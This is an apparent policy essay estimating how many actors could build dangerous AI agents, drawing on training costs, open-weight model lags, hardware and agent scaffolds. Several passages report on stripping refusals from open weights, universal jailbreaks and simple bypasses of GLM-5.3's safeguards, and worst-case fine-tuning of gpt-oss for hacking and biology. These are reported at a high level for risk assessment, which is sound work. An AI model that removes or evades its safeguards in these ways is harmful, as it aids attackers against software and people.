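The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use Nvidia's H800, which can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. If a chip achieves a quarter of that speed and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the ranges of speed and price that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the cost could be between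 $12 million and $56 million. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would cost about a tenth as much.

This covers only the run that produces the released model. Before that run, a company pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu could compare OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies because both disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

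| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that copies what works at the frontier could skip many of the experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question.

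The totals are a better guide to who can pay. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Few organisations can spend $5 billion a year on compute for research, but many large companies and governments could spend $200 million. That wouldn't buy them the best model, but it might buy one not far behind.

### Measuring the falling cost

Matching an older model gets cheaper mainly because developers learn to do more with the same compute, which researchers call improving algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The usual measures also include improvements in training data, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

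Later developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with a 44th of the compute, according to an early measurement, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI objects that this kind of result depends on the benchmark and score researchers choose. An early method might need slightly more compute than a later one to reach an easy score but vastly more to reach a hard one, so choosing the hard score makes the later method look much more efficient.

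Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a formula for a language model's prediction error instead:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time, so a newer model performs as though it had more parameters and training data than it does. For models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year.

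Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 was similar, at about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability directly. Benchmarks usually become too easy within a year or two, so they combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, in this way:

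*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Models within one family of Meta's Llama models have the same training recipe but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates *k*. Across three families, *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

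The result depends heavily on *k*, the rate of progress. The original Llama family gives a *k* of about 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. If *k* is 6, a developer whose compute never grew would still gain about 0.3 points of capability a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier. That developer would fall further behind the leaders but still surpass their old models.

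Scher used a simpler method and got a much higher figure. For each of several scores on the ten-benchmark index, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to them to see how fast the compute requirement fell. The median result was a sixteenfold fall each year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about sixtyfold. After considering other research, Scher put his best guess at twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

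### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025, when developers were also making large gains in post-training, which teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. His estimate should therefore be higher than the 2024 one, even if pre-training kept improving at the old rate.

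Scher was also measuring catch-up progress, or how quickly others can reproduce a capability that already exists. Leaders face a harder problem because nobody has shown them what works. Followers can read the leaders' publications and use distillation, which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier language model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main estimate, but Scher included them because followers will use whatever models are available.

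Catch-up is the more relevant measure for counting builders. But it partly depends on access to the leaders' models, so costs will probably fall more slowly for a builder without that access than Scher's figures suggest.

Scher's method is also sensitive to a few unusual models. For individual scores, his estimates of the yearly fall range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The series with the largest fall begins with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. However, when a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for the high estimate, Scher removed both and found that the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

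The critic accepted this, and agreed that a threefold fall was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. He still thought Scher's method exaggerated the rate, because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and because newer models use more compute when they answer. The second reason matters less for a builder who wants to do something terrible once and can pay a lot to run the model.

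Even the lower estimates may be wrong. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and Ho acknowledges that this could have made the estimate several times too high. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so builders with little compute benefit less from them. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

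Ho now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. He finds this rate suspicious because it would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains much of the improvement, but isn't sure it explains enough.

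### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If the compute needed to match its result falls by a factor of *r* each year and chip prices stay the same, the cost reaches $1 million after ln 100 / ln *r* years, as shown in the second column. The third column also assumes that chips keep improving at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year. The last column shows the cost of a frontier run at the date in the second column, assuming that it also starts at $100 million but multiplies by 3.5 each year.

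| Annual fall in compute | Years until $1 million | Years with better chips | Cost of a frontier run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 3.1 | $19 billion |
| 6× | 2.6 | 2.1 | $2.5 billion |
| 16× | 1.7 | 1.5 | $800 million |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.0 | $410 million |

At $1 million, a determined small company could pay for the training run. Whether the delay is one year or four therefore matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use it to prepare defences or negotiate an agreement.

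The whole project would cost more than the training run alone. If the small company spent the same share of its compute budget on experiments as OpenAI, its compute bill would be about $10 million. Some runs fail and have to be restarted. Training data can also be expensive. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, although followers can generate some of theirs with existing models. The company would also need people who know how to train a large model, and salaries don't fall sixfold every year. MIRI counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, which suggests that such people are still scarce.

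These costs would make the total cost fall more slowly than the table suggests, especially near the end, when compute is a small part of it. The number of capable builders would probably still grow. Many builders will also avoid most of the cost by starting from an existing model.

### How many models there will be

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed particular levels of training compute. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would divide their training compute between large and small models in roughly the same way as they did from 2017 to 2023.

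| Training compute | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 51 to 119 (median 77) | 103 to 306 (median 165) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 to 38 (median 24) | 45 to 148 (median 81) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 to 5 (median 2) | 9 to 56 (median 27) |

The forecast's ranges are 90 per cent intervals. When Kumar and Manning published it in April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act uses the lower threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so EU regulators could soon have several times as many models to supervise.

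If the threshold instead rises with the frontier, Kumar and Manning expect no clear upward trend in the number of new models a year through 2028. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The 90 per cent intervals for individual years together span 6 to 35.

This stability comes largely from the method, which assumes that developers always divide compute in the same way, so the number of models near the top can't change much. The historical numbers were less steady, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that the number of models near the frontier will stay about the same, but much stronger evidence that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models.

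Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about fixed thresholds. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts aren't independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Epoch AI is less certain about how many models will be near the frontier. In its median scenario, the largest training run in 2030 uses hardware that costs $200 billion to buy, and developers release 11 models that year with more than a tenth of that run's compute. The number could be 3 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, or 56 if investors spend heavily and spread the money widely. High costs therefore don't necessarily mean few builders, if there is enough investment to fund many projects.

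### How many organisations there are

Neither forecast counts organisations, and one company can release many models. In June 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute. They came from only 12 organisations, with eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were probably below that level but couldn't rule out. Its page still showed these counts in November 2026, so they leave out more than a year of new models.

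The largest training run on the list was Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only five of the 12 organisations had a model trained with at least a tenth of that compute, and all five were American.

| Country | At least 10²⁵ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | None |
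| France | Mistral | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | None |

The shorter list is approximate. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic's largest models speculative, and Meta was still training the model that puts it on the list. Z.ai's largest model, estimated at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fell just short, but the estimate could easily be wrong by enough to put Z.ai on the list.

Those five still looked like the main contenders in compute in 2026. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has the largest known AI data centre, and Epoch AI expects that one Meta is building will have more than twice its capacity by January 2028. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total. But Epoch AI also notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. Some of its owners could train a frontier model if they thought it worth the money, so more organisations could build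 one than have done so.

Counting developers by compute also misses those that use it efficiently. The 12 organisations don't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax or Moonshot, although all four train capable models. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. An agreement that covered only the five American companies would leave out DeepSeek, and so would a worldwide law that exempted models below that threshold.

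## Open-weight releases: how far behind they are and what it takes to run them

Few organisations can train a model near the frontier, but any of them can make one available to everyone by publishing its weights, a very large file, on a website such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the weights can start building agents the same day, without paying for the training run, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars.

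### What a developer gives up

Besides cutting off customers, a provider can watch how they use its model, because every request passes through its computers. If somebody finds a way around the model's refusals, the provider can fix the weakness for everyone at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights. Deleting the published file doesn't restore them, because people who already have a copy can share it and run it on private machines.

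The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because one skilled person can publish a modified model for everyone else. CBS News reports that searching Hugging Face for the usual name for models with their refusals removed returns more than 8,000 results, though many are presumably small models or near-duplicates.

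Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the non-profit FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals on many subjects. But xAI and Google can still fix those models.

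A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a limit to this approach. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool might find such a source on its own. It might also search badly, as people do in fields they don't know, but apparently nobody has tested this directly in large models.

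### How researchers measure the lag

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the world's best models by an average of four months since 1 January. They compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day up to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

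The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is generous to open models. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by a similar amount, seven months.

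AISI tested only hacking. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both attempted 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others that need an expert. They also tried to attack simulated company networks. The largest attack AISI describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index published by the company Artificial Analysis and asked when a closed model first matched each open model's score.

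| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None given, but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |
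| yaroslavvb, general index | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, and the lag does vary. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

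All these measurements are retrospective. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching a closed model from a few months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is not a forecast of how long open models will take to reach 60.

### Do benchmarks flatter open models?

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because open developers tune their models more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which don't count towards the frontier because nobody outside the company can test them.

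The private tests may be slightly unfair to open models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the two Chinese models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Long tasks matter most for agents, and the evidence there is weaker. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer follow a long plan. If planning was the problem, a better scaffold might help. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. Irregular ran the model on hardware of its own choosing and found that it did better on short, well-defined tasks than on multi-stage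 attacks or open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

### Two newer models

AISI also cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

At first, open-weight models seemed unlikely to match the leading American models soon. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together. Their benchmark measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

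Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. On that comparison, open-weight models were less than five months behind in acquiring this ability, though GLM-5.3 may still be worse at it. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite an assessment by CAISI, which does not. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

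Open models have also become useful for ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Toner's adaptation buffer is therefore likely to be short for hacking, unless researchers foresee new abilities well before any model has them. Organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But if open models lag by four to seven months, a hospital that needs fourteen months to get the fixes written and installed would still be exposed for seven to ten months.

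### Safeguards and the worst case

A model can nearly match the frontier in ability while lagging far behind it in safety. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks, or any of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must be incomplete.

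That willingness was useful to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help investigate the July attack.

GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Better refusals would have stopped some casual misuse of GLM-5.3, but people who run the weights themselves could still have removed the refusals.

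Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out what they could do if someone removed the safeguards and trained them to be dangerous. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and trained it to hack as an agent solving security puzzles.

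Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The conclusion was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it doesn't cover today's open models. On Epoch AI's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and a general score is weak evidence of ability in biology. But the main reassurance was that gpt-oss did worse than o3, so developers of stronger models can't rely on it and would have to repeat the experiment. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

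The experiment also measured what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss with 2025 methods. If somebody finds a better training method or scaffold in 2028, it may work on the same weights, and OpenAI won't be able to recall them.

### The computer that runs the model

The weights are free, but running a large model takes an expensive computer. The model normally has to fit in the memory of the AI chips, and its size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, so it takes up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts that to 525 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality.

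An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. One server can hold the half-byte version, with 115 gigabytes left for the text the agents are working on. The one-byte version needs two of these servers, or one with newer chips that have more memory.

Denain and Wu assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the similar H800 chip. At that price, renting an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month. At the H100 price Scher and colleagues give, buying eight would have cost about $250,000 in 2025.

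Other open models vary widely in size. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) gives 320 billion for Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Tunguz, an investor, gives 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The last column of the table below shows the smallest number of H100s that could hold each model at half a byte per parameter with some memory left over.

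| Model | Memory at one byte | Memory at half a byte | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 GB | 160 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 GB | 375 GB | 5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared could run every model in the table except Kimi K3.

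Small models are improving too. RedMonk (2026) compares two on a test of school mathematics. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored about 15 per cent in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93 per cent in May 2026. The Granite model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so it can run on a good laptop. School mathematics is very different from hacking a power station, but the comparison shows how much more capable models that run on the same hardware can become in three years.

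### One agent and a thousand

A single agent would leave most of an eight-chip server idle, because the server can work on many requests at once. A thousand agents would need far more hardware. AISI let each attempt on its simulated networks use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If one server processed a hypothetical 5,000 tokens a second across all its agents, an attempt that used all 100 million would take up about five and a half hours of the server's full capacity and cost $89.

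A thousand attempts would then cost about $89,000 and keep one server busy for 231 days. Finishing them all in a day would take 231 servers, with about 1,850 chips in total. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, intelligence services might or might not notice a cluster of that size.

Paying a hosting company by the token can be cheaper than using a private server. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would cost $1,190, which almost any criminal could afford. But the hosting company could see the requests and refuse them, so someone with a good reason to hide might prefer to pay more for a private server.

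Hardware therefore limits how many agents a builder can run at once much more than it limits who can run one. Anyone who can rent a server for a day can run a dangerous agent if one is enough to cause harm, but if the danger comes from a large swarm, considerably fewer people can build it than have downloaded the weights.

### What governments and developers can still control

| Measure | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
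|---|---|---|
| Withholding or delaying the model | Works | Too late |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works in part | Too late for that model |
| Testing the worst case | Can change the decision to publish | Can only warn defenders |
| Watching requests and banning users | Works for everybody using the model | Works only on services that choose to do it |
| Restricting access to chips | Limits training and use | Limits large-scale use |
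| Protecting likely targets and prosecuting attackers | Works in part | Works in part |

Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The paper, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, begins with a case involving closed models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

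That was a crude measure, but it shows how much control a government can have over a closed model. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the same order would have achieved very little. The order also worked because Anthropic is an American company. But the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China.

Chips are a more promising chokepoint for models that are already public. A government can prevent a hostile group from running a large swarm of agents by denying it large numbers of chips. Keeping a handful of chips from the group is much harder, especially if it can rent them in another country.

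Developers and hosting companies can also put safeguards around a published model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. It should help a business keep its own agents from misbehaving, but people who want to do harm won't install it.

*Beyond the Binary* recommends basing how openly each model is released on its measured risk, with several levels between fully open and fully closed. The decision has to come before release, and so far it is largely up to the developer. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework includes reviews of some closed frontier models' hacking abilities but reportedly doesn't cover open models.

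### Who publishes, and why

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with twelve other open-weight models, and the list gives a fair picture of who publishes strong ones. Eight come from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Three of the others come from Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia.

Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense for a company that isn't in the lead. Customers who wouldn't send their data to a foreign provider can run the model on their own machines, and nobody can change or withdraw their copy later. Other developers may improve the model for free. Chinese President Xi Jinping has also backed open weights while stressing human control of AI, although China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

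A company's incentives can change once its models are good enough to sell. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. It has since published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, but the Beam report counts Qwen 3.8 Max among the open models. Neither company seems to have settled on a policy for releasing weights.

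Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest sign that safety has begun to affect release decisions. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking, with no end date. Two weeks is too short for most hospitals to install security fixes, but a Chinese developer has now accepted that some models need a delay before release.

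Developers can also justify a release by pointing to what is already public, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss. The Beam report rates the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, since criminals gain little from a model that is no better than one they already have. But each slightly stronger release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Over several years, developers could end up releasing a very dangerous model through a series of small steps that each looked harmless at the time.

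## Training a model versus turning an existing one into an agent

A model only turns text into more text. To make an agent from downloaded weights, somebody has to write a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. If good scaffolds were hard to write, far fewer people could build a dangerous agent than could obtain a capable model.

### The loop

A basic scaffold runs a simple loop. It sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result, called the observation, to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

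The conversation is also the agent's memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use what happened at step 1 during step 20 only because the scaffold sends the conversation again. On long tasks the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it or keep notes elsewhere.

mini-SWE-agent, an open-source agent for repairing software, works like this. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, points out that its core loop is about 100 lines long and that its only tool is bash, a standard program for typing commands to a computer. A reader quoted its instructions in a discussion of ghuntley's *How to build a coding agent*. They consist of the task, a request to reply with a single command, and a phrase to print when the work is done.

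Suppose a calendar program gives 1 March as the day after 28 February 2028. The scaffold passes a report of this error to the model, which replies with a command to list the program's files. The scaffold runs the command and returns the list. The model searches the files for "February" and reads the function it finds, which always sets February to 28 days. It sends a command that makes every fourth year a leap year, then another that runs the program's tests. One test fails, because 2100 won't be a leap year. The scaffold adds the error message to the conversation, the model corrects the rule, the tests pass, and the model prints the finishing phrase. The repair takes about eight trips round the loop, and no person planned any of them.

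SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real software problems. In the version run by EvalScope, a tool for testing models, the model explores files in an isolated environment, edits them and submits its changes. In *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues teach beginners to write a working agent in about 60 lines of code. They say this design can solve up to 74 per cent of the problems. That score was achieved with Gemini 3 Pro, according to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The model may have seen some of the problems and solutions in training, since they are public, but the result still shows how little code a useful agent needs.

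Nothing in those 60 lines is specific to repairing software. With a different task in the prompt, the same loop could search a company's network for weaknesses, if the model was good enough and didn't refuse.

### Between writing a loop and training a model

In an afternoon, an ordinary programmer can write the loop that turns an existing model into an agent. After that, the only expense is running the model. AISI's longest hacking attempts cost between about $1 and $85 each, depending on the model. Training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars.

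Further training of an existing model falls between these two. The best-known price for it comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made it. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model it had already trained, and gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. In the initial experiment, the company rewarded correct final answers without prescribing how the model should reach them. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The company then added further stages, partly because that model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

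Training R1 cost $294,000, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that the base model had cost roughly $6 million. The software developer Simon Willison gives DeepSeek's figures for that model, V3, as 2,788,000 chip-hours and $5,576,000, or $2 an hour. At the same rate, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on the 512 chips DeepSeek used. R1's training cost about a nineteenth as much as V3's.

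Producing V3 may have cost far more than even the $6 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, though the higher ones presumably count much more than the final run. Someone who downloads V3 doesn't have to pay for any of this, so the $294,000 is a reasonable guide to what a skilled follower might spend on compute, but it greatly understates the cost of building R1 from nothing.

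The $294,000 also didn't pay for an agent. Guo and colleagues say that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, although they expected to fix this easily in the next version. Training a model as an agent requires environments where the model can practice using commands, and a reliable way to check whether it succeeded. One attempt may take hundreds of steps, so agent training could easily cost more than R1's training.

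This training can still be worth paying for. Raschka says in *Components of A Coding Agent* that models usually benefit from some training for the harness they will work in. He points out that OpenAI used to maintain a separate version of GPT-5.3 for programming, called GPT-5.3-Codex. But builders can often skip this step because open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do agent tasks when downloaded. A criminal might only need to train such a model enough to remove its refusals.

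### How much a scaffold adds

In 2023, when most language models were trained mainly to chat, additions of this kind made a large difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of extra training. It compared them using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the score of a model with it.

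Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Where extra training was needed, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
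| WebGPT: learning to answer questions with a web browser | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: working through a problem step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| LATS: an agent scaffold, tested on programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |

These gains apply only to particular tasks. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with history, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's experiments, and they don't have much confidence in any single estimate. They concluded more generally that many more people could extend a frontier model's abilities than could train one.

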